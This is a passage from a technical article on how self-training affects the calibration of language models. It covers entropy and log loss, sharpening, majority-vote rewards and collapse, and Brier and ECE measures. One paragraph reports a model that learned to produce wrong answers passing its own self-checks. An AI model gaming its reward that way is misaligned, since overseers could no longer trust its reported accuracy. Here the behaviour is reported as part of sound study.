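where uncertainty is the expected loss of someone who always issues the overall distribution of outcomes, as the unconditional forecaster does. The informed and sign-reversed forecasters both have a resolution of 0.347 nats, since each forecast reveals the state of the atmosphere to anyone who knows how to read it. The difference between them is in miscalibration, which is 0 for one and 2 nats for the other. A self-trained model's entropy might likewise fall because its probabilities have become more informative, because they have become more miscalibrated, or for both reasons at once.

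### Comparing entropy with log loss

The equality of entropy and log loss gives us a simple test for models that answer questions. Take all the questions on which a model gives its options the same probabilities, for instance 70%, 20% and 10%. If the model is calibrated on every option, the first option is correct on 70% of these questions, the second on 20% and the third on 10%. The average log loss is then

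0.7 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.2 × (−ln 0.2) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.1)

which is exactly the entropy of the model's distribution. The same is true of every other group of questions, so the averages over the whole test must be equal too. If they differ by more than sampling error, the model is not calibrated on every option.

For questions with two options we can say how large the difference is. If a model holds a group of answers at confidence c and a share a of them is right, then

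log loss − entropy = (c − a) × ln(c / (1 − c))

The first factor is the overconfidence gap for that group. The second is positive whenever confidence c is above 50%, and it grows as c rises. The model is therefore overconfident if log loss exceeds entropy and underconfident if log loss is lower. Under key B, log loss exceeds entropy by 0.20 × 2.197 = 0.44 nats.

A model whose average confidence equals its accuracy can still be miscalibrated, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives another 100 with 75% confidence and gets 85 right. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 82.5%, but it is overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second.

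| | Held at 90% | Held at 75% | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 95% | 87.5% |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.325 | 0.562 | 0.444 |
| Log loss (nats) | 0.545 | 0.343 | 0.444 |

The two averages are equal, but the model is overconfident by 10 points on one group and underconfident by 20 on the other, which gives an ECE of 0.15. It is also right more often on the answers it is less confident in.

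With three or more options, log loss can differ from entropy even when a model's confidence in its chosen answer is calibrated. Consider a model that always gives its options 60%, 30% and 10%. The first option is correct 60% of the time, so the model's confidence in it is calibrated, but whenever the first is wrong, the third is correct. The log loss is 1.228 nats and the entropy is 0.898 nats. The whole difference comes from how the model splits the remaining 40% between the other two options.

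### Generated text compared with human text

For text with no single correct answer, such as stories and encyclopedia articles, researchers use human writing as the reference. They give the model the opening of a human-written passage and compute its log loss on the words that followed. Then the model writes its own continuation, and they compute the entropy of its predictions at each step. Braverman, Chen and colleagues introduced this comparison in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) and found that entropy per token rose sharply as the models of the time wrote longer texts.

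Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the test on four families of open models, with about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used Wikipedia articles, short stories from an internet forum and solutions to programming problems. Each model continued 128 tokens of human text with up to 1,024 tokens of its own, with 5,000 examples in each setting. Most of the tests used base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions.

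The base models' entropy was well above their log loss, and the difference grew as the text got longer. Their log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly at later tokens, so human writing did not become harder to predict as it went on. Cao and colleagues attribute the rise in entropy to accumulating errors. During training, a model always predicts the next token of a human text, but when it writes, it continues from its own earlier tokens. One odd choice can leave it with a passage unlike anything it saw in training. Its next predictions are then less certain, which makes another odd choice more likely.

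Larger models had nearly the same problem with prose. By the fitted trends, a model ten times as large has about 11% less error on prose and about half the error on code. In the samples Cao and colleagues print from one 14-billion-parameter model, continuations with very high entropy are incoherent, those with very low entropy are repetitive or copy the training data word for word, and those in between read well.

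A base model that writes at length therefore often starts with too much entropy, and reducing it somewhat corrects an error. When the assumption that the model was calibrated before self-training is wrong, this is a common reason.

However, the usual ways of reducing entropy tend to raise log loss, which means that the model gives less probability to what people had actually written. When Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature in steps from 1 to 0.8, each step had both effects. Instruction tuning also had both effects in most of the models, and in the largest ones it reduced entropy too far, to below their log loss. The Llama 3 models were an exception, since instruction tuning seemed to increase their entropy error. Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in the settings of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but they had not resolved this when they published.

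A fall in entropy can bring one model's entropy closer to its log loss and push another's below it, so we need the log loss to tell which has happened. Lowering entropy also doesn't have to raise log loss. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure could in theory match a model's entropy to its log loss without raising the log loss, if other models could accurately predict how uncertain the text would become after each possible next token. The procedure is impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step.

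These results bear only indirectly on self-training. Instruction tuning usually uses different data than self-training does, and log loss on human text measures how well a model covers human writing, not how often its answers are right. A model's entropy could match its log loss on short stories while the model is still overconfident on exam questions. Cao and colleagues also compare averages over all prompts. They point out that a stricter test would compare entropy with log loss within groups of prompts that have similar entropy, which would catch some errors that cancel in an average.

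### Entropy as a predictor of errors

Models make more mistakes on questions where their answers vary, which is why semantic entropy is useful for detecting wrong answers. This relationship holds across questions for a single model, so we can use it to rank the model's answers by how likely they are to be wrong, but not to work out how many are wrong. If it also held for the same model before and after training, lower entropy would suggest fewer errors rather than overconfidence.

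Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, describe entropy scores as good at ranking but "inherently uncalibrated", since they do not correspond to probabilities. To convert them, they use Platt scaling, which fits the curve

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A × s + B)))

where s is the entropy score. The constants A and B come from a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The information about how often the model errs enters through those marks.

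A curve fitted before training to predict error rate from entropy may be wrong afterward. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are wrong when its answer entropy is 0.6 nats and 5% are wrong when it is 0.2 nats, and we fit the curve through these two points. Training then halves the entropy on every question without changing any of the chosen answers, so the questions keep the same ranking by entropy. The answers that had an entropy of 0.6 nats now have 0.3 and are still wrong 30% of the time, but the old curve predicts an error rate of 8%. We would have to grade a new set of answers to correct the curve.

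Experiments by Jenane and colleagues show that two versions of a model can rank errors almost equally well but differ greatly in calibration. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia questions to write down how likely its answer was to be wrong, keeping the answers fixed. They rewarded one version for matching the Platt-scaled entropy and the other for matching the right-or-wrong marks directly. They tested both on school-level word problems, which neither had seen in this training. The versions scored 66.7 and 66.9 for ranking errors, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, but the entropy version had an ECE of 3.15% and the other 33.28%. The entropy version's low ECE suggests that a good conversion from entropy to error probability can sometimes carry over to a new kind of question, although the experiment covers only one model and doesn't test whether a conversion survives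 further training of the model that produces the answers.

### When entropy is close to zero

Low entropy can help prove overconfidence. The model in the earlier example that never changed its answers had a final-answer entropy of zero but was right on only 70 of 100 questions. It was therefore overconfident, whether or not it had been calibrated before training.

The reasoning also works when entropy is low but not zero. Entropy is the average surprise over all the possible answers, and no answer has a lower surprise than the most probable one, −ln c. The entropy H therefore can't be less than −ln c, which means that

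c ≥ exp(−H)

The same inequality holds for the mean confidence and mean entropy over a set of questions. If a model's mean entropy over final answers is 0.05 nats, its mean confidence is at least 95.1%. If its accuracy is 70%, the model is overconfident by at least 25 percentage points.

This proof depends on the accuracy figure, because a model with the same entropy and 97% accuracy could be perfectly calibrated. GPT-5.6 Sol's colourings were nearly identical across attempts, and all were valid. The guarantee also weakens quickly as entropy rises. At 0.325 nats, the inequality guarantees only that mean confidence is at least 72%, although the model in the two-answer-key example is 90% confident.

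The entropy must also be over final answers, because the average next-token entropy can look like zero on a graph while the answers still vary. If responses are 500 tokens long and the average is 0.01 nats per token, the entropy over responses is about 5 nats. This equals the entropy of 148 equally likely responses, which could end in several different answers. The inequality then guarantees only that confidence is at least about 0.7%, which is too low to be useful.

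A zero also proves nothing if it comes from the sampling settings, as it does when a tester always takes the most probable token.

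## When a rise in confidence is warranted

A model that becomes more certain has earned its certainty if its favoured answers are right more often than before, or if it was too hesitant to begin with. To make this exact, let C be the model's mean confidence on a set of questions and A its top-answer accuracy, the share of questions on which its most probable answer is right. With 0 for before training and 1 for after, a rise in confidence is warranted sharpening if

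C₁ − C₀ ≤ (A₁ − A₀) + max(0, A₀ − C₀)

The last term is the model's initial underconfidence, which is zero if the model started out calibrated or overconfident. Suppose confidence rises from 60% to 80% while top-answer accuracy rises from 65% to 75%. The gain in accuracy justifies 10 of the 20 points, and the initial underconfidence justifies 5 more. The remaining 5 are unwarranted and leave the model overconfident by 5 points. A model that was overconfident before training can meet the condition and still be overconfident afterward, as long as its overconfidence hasn't grown.

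### Sharpening that keeps the same top answers

Suppose training only moves probability onto the answer the model already ranked first on each question. The top answers stay the same, so top-answer accuracy can't change. If the model was calibrated at the start, any added confidence makes it overconfident.

Sampled accuracy, the share of randomly drawn answers that are right, can still rise. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to its favoured option on each of 100 two-option questions, and the favoured option is right on 70 of them. A random draw is right 70% of the time on those 70 questions and 30% of the time on the other 30, where the less favoured option is the right one. Sampled accuracy is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. The table shows how it changes as training concentrates the probabilities.

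| Confidence | Sampled accuracy | Top-answer accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 0 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 66% | 70% | +0.20 | 0.765 |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | +0.30 | infinite |

Sharpening does improve sampled accuracy, since someone who asks each of the 100 questions once now gets 70 right answers instead of 58. But taking the original model's most common answer over many samples would have given the same 70. The disagreement among those samples would also have shown how far to trust each answer, whereas the sharpened model gives the same answer every time, even on the 30 questions it gets wrong.

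Many papers on self-training report only sampled accuracy, so their gains could be of this kind. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a test on Qwen3-14B in which reward training raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64. It concludes that the training sharpened the model without expanding what it could solve. That may be right, but neither figure shows how often the model's most probable answer was correct, so we can't tell from them whether any added confidence was warranted.

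### The sharpening account of self-improvement

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives the general account of how a model can improve by training on its own outputs without outside feedback. In this account, a model may assign high probability to good responses that it has trouble finding. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is intractable in the worst case, and a model that picks one token at a time often misses it.

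Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards responses to which the model itself gives a high score. In the simplest version, the score is the log-probability of the whole response. They call a model sharpened if it gives at least 1 − δ of its probability to the original model's most probable response, on all but a small fraction ε of prompts. One method is to sample N responses to each prompt, keep the most probable one and fine-tune on those. Another is reinforcement learning with the log-probability as the reward and a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. The ideal outcome of the second method gives each response y a probability proportional to

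π(y)^(1 + 1/β)

where π(y) is its original probability. With β = 1, this squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which is the same as a temperature of 0.5 applied to whole responses. Methods that rely on sampling have a cost that depends on how often the best response turns up. If its probability is 1%, we need about 100 samples to expect to see it once.

In tests with up to 50 samples per prompt, choosing the most probable response beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. It beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, for only some combinations. It sometimes did worse with more samples, either because a weak model's probabilities predicted correctness poorly or because the most probable responses were short and skipped the reasoning. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses transferred some of the benefit to the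 model itself. Phi3.5-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, had a relative accuracy gain over greedy decoding of about 19% on competition mathematics and about 2% on school-level word problems.

These experiments measured accuracy, not calibration. By definition, however, a sharpened model gives a probability of at least 1 − δ to a single response on nearly every prompt, including the hard ones. If δ is small, the model can be calibrated only if those responses are nearly always right.

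Sharpening whole responses can, however, change which final answer is most probable. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40%, all on one response, and a wrong answer has 60%, spread evenly over six responses. Squaring the probability of each response gives 0.16 for the right answer and 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 for the wrong one, or 73% and 27% after rescaling, so the top answer is now correct. If the 60% answer were the right one, squaring would instead replace a right answer with a wrong one. Only experiments can show which case is more common. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that modest fine-tuning towards this kind of distribution raised pass@k, and takes this as a sign that the fine-tuning brought out correct reasoning the model already had, rather than merely narrowing the output.

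### How majority voting raises confidence

Majority voting acts on final answers directly, which makes its effect on confidence easy to calculate. He and colleagues start from a standard objective in reinforcement learning, which is to maximize the expected reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the current model. For a fixed reward r, the best possible distribution is

π*(y) = π(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

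where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Majority voting gives a reward of 1 to the majority responses only, so each of them gains a factor of e^(1/β) before rescaling. If the majority answer has a total probability p, its new probability is

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of an answer divided by the probability of all the others:

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

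Each idealised step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same number, which is 2.718 when β = 1. An answer with a probability of 60% has odds of 1.5. One step raises the odds to 4.08 (80%), and a second raises them to 11.1 (92%). Real training samples again after each small update, so each update produces only part of this increase.

The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so it raises a wrong majority answer from 60% to 92% just as it would a right one. Suppose a calibrated model gives its top answer a probability of 60% on each of 100 two-option questions. After two idealised steps, its sampled accuracy rises from 52% to 58% and its top-answer accuracy stays at 60%, but its overconfidence gap grows from 0 to +0.32.

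He et al. prove that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and each update raises its probability. In this idealized case, responses that give the majority answer keep their relative proportions throughout, so the model loses its other answers but keeps all its ways of reaching the majority answer.

### Rising reward and falling accuracy

The derivation treats each question separately and predicts that top-answer accuracy stays constant. But when He and colleagues trained on many questions at once, accuracy rose and then fell.

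In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with the true answers. Early on, the majority-vote run matched or beat the true-answer run on three sets of competition problems. Later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The average reward in such a run is the share of samples that agree with the majority, which also measures the model's confidence, so the model was becoming more confident as it became less accurate. Tuning the settings mostly changed when the decline began, and even the most stable runs collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

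Other rewards for certainty led to odder failures. Rewarding the product of the token probabilities taught the model to write very short answers, and rewarding low average entropy led it to pad its responses with repetition. In both cases the model became more predictable for reasons unrelated to whether its answers were correct.

To see how training affects individual problems, He and colleagues trained the same model on 25 problems one at a time, for 100 passes each. The reward was the average log-probability of the response's tokens, not a vote. Training changed the greedy answer from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong. In the two corrected cases, the highest-reward sample was usually right even while the greedy answer was still wrong, so the model already favoured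 the right answer by average log-probability, and training changed the greedy answer to match.

### Why many problems can collapse onto one answer

If training only sharpened the model towards its own majority answer on each problem, accuracy would level off rather than fall. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the fall comes from parameters that problems share. These move all answers in the same direction, for example by making one number more likely everywhere. When a model trains on N problems, each problem's own parameters get about 1/N of the updates, while a shared parameter gets updates from all of them.

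In Ding's simplest model, each problem has two possible answers and the model votes with three samples. If the favoured answer has probability p, the average push towards it is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is zero when p is 50%, grows until p reaches about 79%, and shrinks back to zero at 100%. Suppose the model favours answer A at 62% on half the problems and answer B at 62% on the other half, so that their pushes on the shared parameter cancel. A random fluctuation then shifts the model slightly towards A on every problem. The push towards A gets stronger because the problems where the model favours A move further from 50%, and the push towards B gets weaker because the others move closer to 50%. The pushes no longer cancel, so the shared parameter moves further towards A and the imbalance grows. Above 79%, more confidence weakens the push, so the imbalance shrinks instead.

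The result depends on whether the problems pass 79% before the shared drift flips the ones that favour B. Adding training problems slows the individual sharpening but not the shared drift, so beyond a critical number every problem ends up with the same answer. In one set of simulations, the model began with 62% confidence, its majority answer was correct on 80% of the problems, and the critical number was about 536. Accuracy stayed near 80% below that number but fell to chance (50%) above it, while the reward rose to 0.999.

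This fits a result from He and colleagues, whose model stayed stable when trained on 128 problems or fewer and collapsed on 512 or more. The numbers are similar by coincidence, since the critical number in Ding's simulations ranged from 60 to 5,750 depending on how strongly the problems were linked.

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to identify which half of a six-digit input had the larger sum. A version in which any shared shift cancels out never collapsed, but collapse returned when Ding added a shared bias. A bonus for keeping the pooled answers balanced stopped the network from giving the same answer to every question, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers settled into an arbitrary pattern. A model can therefore vary its answers across questions and still be falsely certain of each one.

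The theory is still far from being able to predict collapse in practice. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, and predictions made from the small network before training were right in 71% of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time.

Wrong votes also harm training more directly. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that the share of correct majority votes declined steadily before accuracy dropped sharply. Training stayed stable when they gave zero weight to the problems with wrong votes, but this requires knowing the true answer to every problem. Their method instead trains a small classifier to estimate which votes are reliable and obtains true answers for 20% of the problems, choosing those where the true answer should change the training signal most. It drops the remaining doubtful problems. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics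 benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 base model.

| Training signal | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, plus true answers for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Reliable votes, plus true answers for a chosen 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Supplying true answers for a random fifth of the problems barely changed accuracy when the wrong votes stayed in the training data. The selective method closed 55% to 88% of the accuracy gap between majority voting and full supervision. Both results measure the accuracy of sampled answers, so they don't show how much of the models' confidence was warranted.

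### How outside verification earns confidence

When the reward is based on true answers, the same formula that entrenches a wrong majority can overturn it. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a wrong answer 70% of the time. Majority voting would push the wrong answer towards 100%. With β = 1, rewarding the right answer instead multiplies its odds by 2.718 at each step, raising its probability from 30% to 54% and then to 76%. The right answer becomes the top answer after the first step, and the model then grows more confident in it.

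*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) used reinforcement learning on three small models, either to sharpen their output distributions or to reward correct answers, so that the reward was the main difference. Sharpening alone produced limited gains and tended to be unstable, while rewarding correct answers produced larger and steadier gains in mathematics.

Training on verified rewards may also produce answers that sharpening would almost never find. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained on verified rewards, one using GRPO and the other using the paper's own method. Each model had a large but finite number of attempts at the AIME 2025 problems. The version trained with the paper's method solved three problems that the other two models didn't, and both of them gave its solutions very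 low probability. Three is a small number of problems, and a model can solve a problem at least once without the correct answer being its most probable one.

Verification doesn't always need an answer key, because checking can be much easier than solving. He et al. tested this on arithmetic puzzles in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using the model's judgements of its own attempts as the reward. Accuracy rose well above what a reward for certainty achieved. Around step 200 the rewards became less accurate as the model learned to produce wrong answers that passed its own checks, but they later recovered. Unlike a majority vote, working out whether an expression equals the target can expose an error that most of the samples share.

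### Why a correctness filter does not guarantee calibration

A filter that keeps only correct solutions adds outside information about the training questions, but not about how often the same approach will work on new ones.

Suppose a model uses a shortcut on a certain type of problem 60% of the time, and the shortcut gives the right answer to 60% of such problems. The rest of the time, the model gives scattered wrong answers. Its top answer comes from the shortcut, and the model is calibrated because it gives that answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. We sample one solution to each of 100 problems and keep the correct ones. About 36 remain, all of which use the shortcut, and training on them teaches the model to use it every time. On new problems of this type, sampled accuracy rises from 36% to 60%, but top-answer accuracy stays at 60% while confidence approaches 100%. The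 increase in confidence is unwarranted even though every training example was correct, because the training data excluded the problems on which the shortcut fails, which could have corrected it.

The result can be better if the model learns to recognize when the shortcut works, or if the filter also keeps solutions that use a sounder method. *Know When You're Wrong* shows that good calibration is possible. Its models fine-tuned on their own correct solutions to the word problems and trivia questions had an average ECE of 0.034 and scored 0.879 for ranking right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. Reinforcement learning also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, mainly by raising accuracy, but its ranking score was only 0.809.

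A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one can itself encourage too much certainty. Suppose everything a model can learn about a question supports one answer at 60% and another at 40%. If it gives the first answer with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. Log loss, by contrast, is lowest at q = 0.6. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this as an incentive to guess when uncertain. One remedy is to have the model state its confidence and to include a proper scoring rule in the reward, which is a score with the best expected value when the stated probability is the true one. For some rules of this kind, there is a proof that the combined reward favours answers that are both accurate and calibrated.

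### Learning that transfers between questions

Training on one question can correct the answer to another, because both answers depend on the same parameters. In Ding's model, this shared dependence also drives collapse.

He and colleagues trained their 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on six problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. Each time, the model then correctly answered two other problems that it had initially got wrong. This test was favourable, because the model had also corrected those two problems when it trained on them directly. In a broader test, they trained the model on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority votes were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answers and the model had become badly overconfident on these problems as it converged on its mistakes, but its accuracy on two sets of competition problems had improved.

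Some of this improvement may be shallow. He and colleagues mention an earlier explanation that the early gains in such training come from learning the expected output format. Learning the format can make more top answers count as correct, and a rise in confidence is warranted to that extent, but the possible gain is limited.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) gives more direct evidence that majority-vote training can correct a model's top answers. After this training, held-out problems whose majority answer had been wrong gained a correct majority about three times as often as resampling alone would produce. The paper attributes this to each update adding up signals from many problems, so errors on individual problems can partly cancel. When training used true labels, randomly corrupting up to 30% of them did not change the direction of the update. Even so, training on true labels led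 to higher majority accuracy on held-out problems, and majority-vote training mainly sharpened individual samples. The argument that sharpening can't change top answers therefore holds exactly only for training that acts on each question separately. In real training, transfer between questions can justify some of the rise in confidence, but we need to measure how much.

### Why base models often start out calibrated

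Whether a model has room for more confidence depends on its initial calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They measured confidence by how much 50 sampled responses to each question agreed in meaning. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones did about as well as large ones.

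Nakkiran and colleagues attribute base models' calibration to training that minimizes log loss on text from outside the model. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of two-option questions but right on only 60% of them. Its average log loss is 0.696 nats, which would fall to 0.673 if it lowered its confidence to 60%. They prove that, in general, a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule for adjusting it, such as "whenever it is 70%, make it 60%", would lower the log loss. Pretraining should find such improvements if they are easy to learn.

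Corrections to a model's confidence are easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. Otherwise it can't adjust the first word's probabilities to make a given answer more or less likely. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to predict a model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. Where the add-ons predicted well, the models also tended to be well calibrated. Parts of the argument are conjecture, and it applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining data. On a test built from common misconceptions, for example, a model could be miscalibrated even if it predicts its own answers well.

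The argument gives no reason to expect calibration after training with other objectives, and instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences between pairs of responses. Fine-tuning on examples still minimizes log loss, while preference training doesn't.

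Models given chain-of-thought prompting, in which they write out their reasoning before answering, can also be miscalibrated. They generally can't predict their final answer before they have done the reasoning. On mathematics problems, base models that reasoned this way were underconfident. On the school-level word problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but often only modestly more frequent than the others. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned this way were also underconfident on these word problems, but overconfident on harder ones.

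Sharpening an underconfident model can be warranted. Suppose a model's top answers are right 95% of the time, but it gives them only 60% confidence. Two idealised steps of majority voting with β = 1 would raise its confidence to 92% and remove most of the calibration error. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports a similar gain from rewarding a model for a large difference in probability between its preferred answer tokens and the runners-up. Both accuracy and calibration improved substantially in models that had been poorly calibrated. Models that were already well calibrated had less to gain.

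The majority-vote reward doesn't show when to stop training. A third step would raise the confidence of the model in the example to 97%, above its accuracy of 95%, and the reward would keep rising. In pretraining, log loss on outside text would lower the confidence again. But when a model trains on its own unfiltered outputs, an answer it gives 70% probability makes up about 70% of the training examples, whether it is right on 60% of such questions or 95%. Log loss on those examples is lowest when the model stays at 70%, so training doesn't correct the error. With exact sampling, the expected change in confidence is therefore zero. Sumit and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment. If we sample with top-p or keep only the majority answer, the favoured answer is overrepresented in the training examples, so minimising log loss makes the model more confident.

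## Measurements that separate warranted confidence from overconfidence

When a model supplies its own reward, that reward can keep rising after the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy, so we need labelled questions to tell whether added confidence is warranted. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 two-option questions before any self-training. The model gives every answer it chooses 70% confidence and gets 700 right. The developer then tries three training recipes, each producing a model that gives every chosen answer 90% confidence. Model A gets 900 right, model B gets 700 and model C gets 800.

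| | Base | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 70% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Top-answer accuracy | 70% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Entropy per question (nats) | 0.611 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Log loss (nats) | 0.611 | 0.325 | 0.765 | 0.545 |
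| Refitted temperature | 1 | 1 | 2.59 | 1.58 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three trained models have the same entropy, but all of A's extra confidence is warranted, none of B's is, and half of C's is.

### The gap, the reliability diagram and the calibration error

The change in the overconfidence gap is the most direct measurement. Confidence rose by 20 points in all three models, and subtracting each model's gain in accuracy gives a change in the gap of 0 points for A, 20 for B and 10 for C. Since the gap is an average over all questions, it can't show whether the error is spread evenly or concentrated in a few answers.

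A reliability diagram drawn before and after training shows where the error is. The base model's single point lies on the diagonal, at 70% confidence and 70% accuracy. Model A's point moved up the diagonal to 90% confidence and 90% accuracy. Model B's point moved straight to the right because its confidence rose and its accuracy didn't. Model C's point lies between those of Models A and B, below the diagonal.

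Training moves answers from one confidence bin to another, so comparing a single bin before and after can mislead. Suppose the base model gave 100 answers 90% confidence and got 90 of them right. Training then raises its confidence on 200 other answers from 70% to 90%, and 140 of those are right. Accuracy in the 90% bin falls to 77%, although the original 100 answers haven't changed. A reliability diagram can also mislead if each point is drawn at the centre of its bin. Silva Filho and colleagues show that this can make a calibrated model look wrong by up to half the bin's width, so it is better to draw the point at the bin's mean confidence.

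Expected calibration error (ECE) has no sign, so model B would score the same 0.20 if it were 20 points underconfident. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, split this kind of error exactly into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. The ECE is the sum of the two parts and the overconfidence gap is their difference, so anyone who knows both totals can recover the parts:

overconfident part = (ECE + gap) / 2

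underconfident part = (ECE − gap) / 2

An ECE of 0.08 with a gap of +0.04, for example, means 0.06 of overconfidence and 0.02 of underconfidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) uses a related one-sided score, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and gives more weight to bins with high confidence. One model in that paper had an ECE of 0.141 but a one-sided score of only 0.008, so most of its error was probably underconfidence, which the ECE alone would not show.

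A low ECE doesn't mean that a model's confidence is useful. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports 30% confidence on every question and gets 30% right. Its ECE is close to zero, but a user can't tell from its confidence which answers to trust.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The score reflects both calibration and how useful the confidence is, and simple algebra separates the two.

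Take a group of answers to which a model gives the same confidence c, and let a be the share that are right. Each right answer contributes (1 − c)² and each wrong one c², so the average is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = a − 2ac + c²

Adding and subtracting a² turns this into

(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is the squared calibration error of the group. The second doesn't contain c, so changing the confidence can't reduce it. The two terms for the four models are as follows.

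| | Base | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration term | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Remainder | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Model B has the same remainder as the base model, so its worse score is due entirely to miscalibration. Model C is miscalibrated but still scores better than the calibrated base model. C gets more answers right, which lowers the remainder by 0.05 and outweighs the 0.01 rise in the calibration term. If a paper reports only that the Brier score improved, readers can't tell that C is overconfident.

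Whether C is the better model depends on how people use it. In the earlier example, a company sends every answer below 80% confidence to a human checker. The checker sees all 1,000 of the base model's answers but none of model C's, so 200 of C's mistakes go out unchecked, when its stated confidence implied 100.

When a model uses several levels of confidence, we can split the remainder again. Let wₖ be the share of answers in group k, cₖ their confidence, aₖ their accuracy and ā the accuracy over all groups. Then

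Brier score = ā(1 − ā) − Σ wₖ(aₖ − ā)² + Σ wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)²

These three terms are the uncertainty, resolution and miscalibration of Pohle's formula, worked out for squared error. Resolution is the variance of accuracy between groups. It is large when the model is right much more often at some levels of confidence than at others. Higher resolution lowers the score, so the score rewards informative confidence.

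Suppose a fourth recipe produces model D, which gets 700 answers right, the same number as the base model. It gives 500 answers 90% confidence and gets 450 of them right, and it gives the other 500 answers 50% confidence and gets 250 right. D is calibrated, and the variance term is 0.04, so its Brier score is 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.17. Model C has the same score because it answers more questions correctly, although it is overconfident. D's improvement comes from its confidence levels, which users can use to decide which half of its answers to check.

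Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that the same split works for every strictly proper score, meaning any score whose expected value is best only when the forecaster gives the true probabilities. Bröcker also warns that when two forecasters are both miscalibrated, the one with strictly better information can still get the worse total score, because its poor calibration can outweigh the other's poor resolution. In a rain forecast, the uncertainty term depends only on the weather, but when a language model rates its confidence in its own answers, the term depends on the model's accuracy. A model that becomes more accurate therefore usually gets a better Brier score even if its confidence becomes less reliable.

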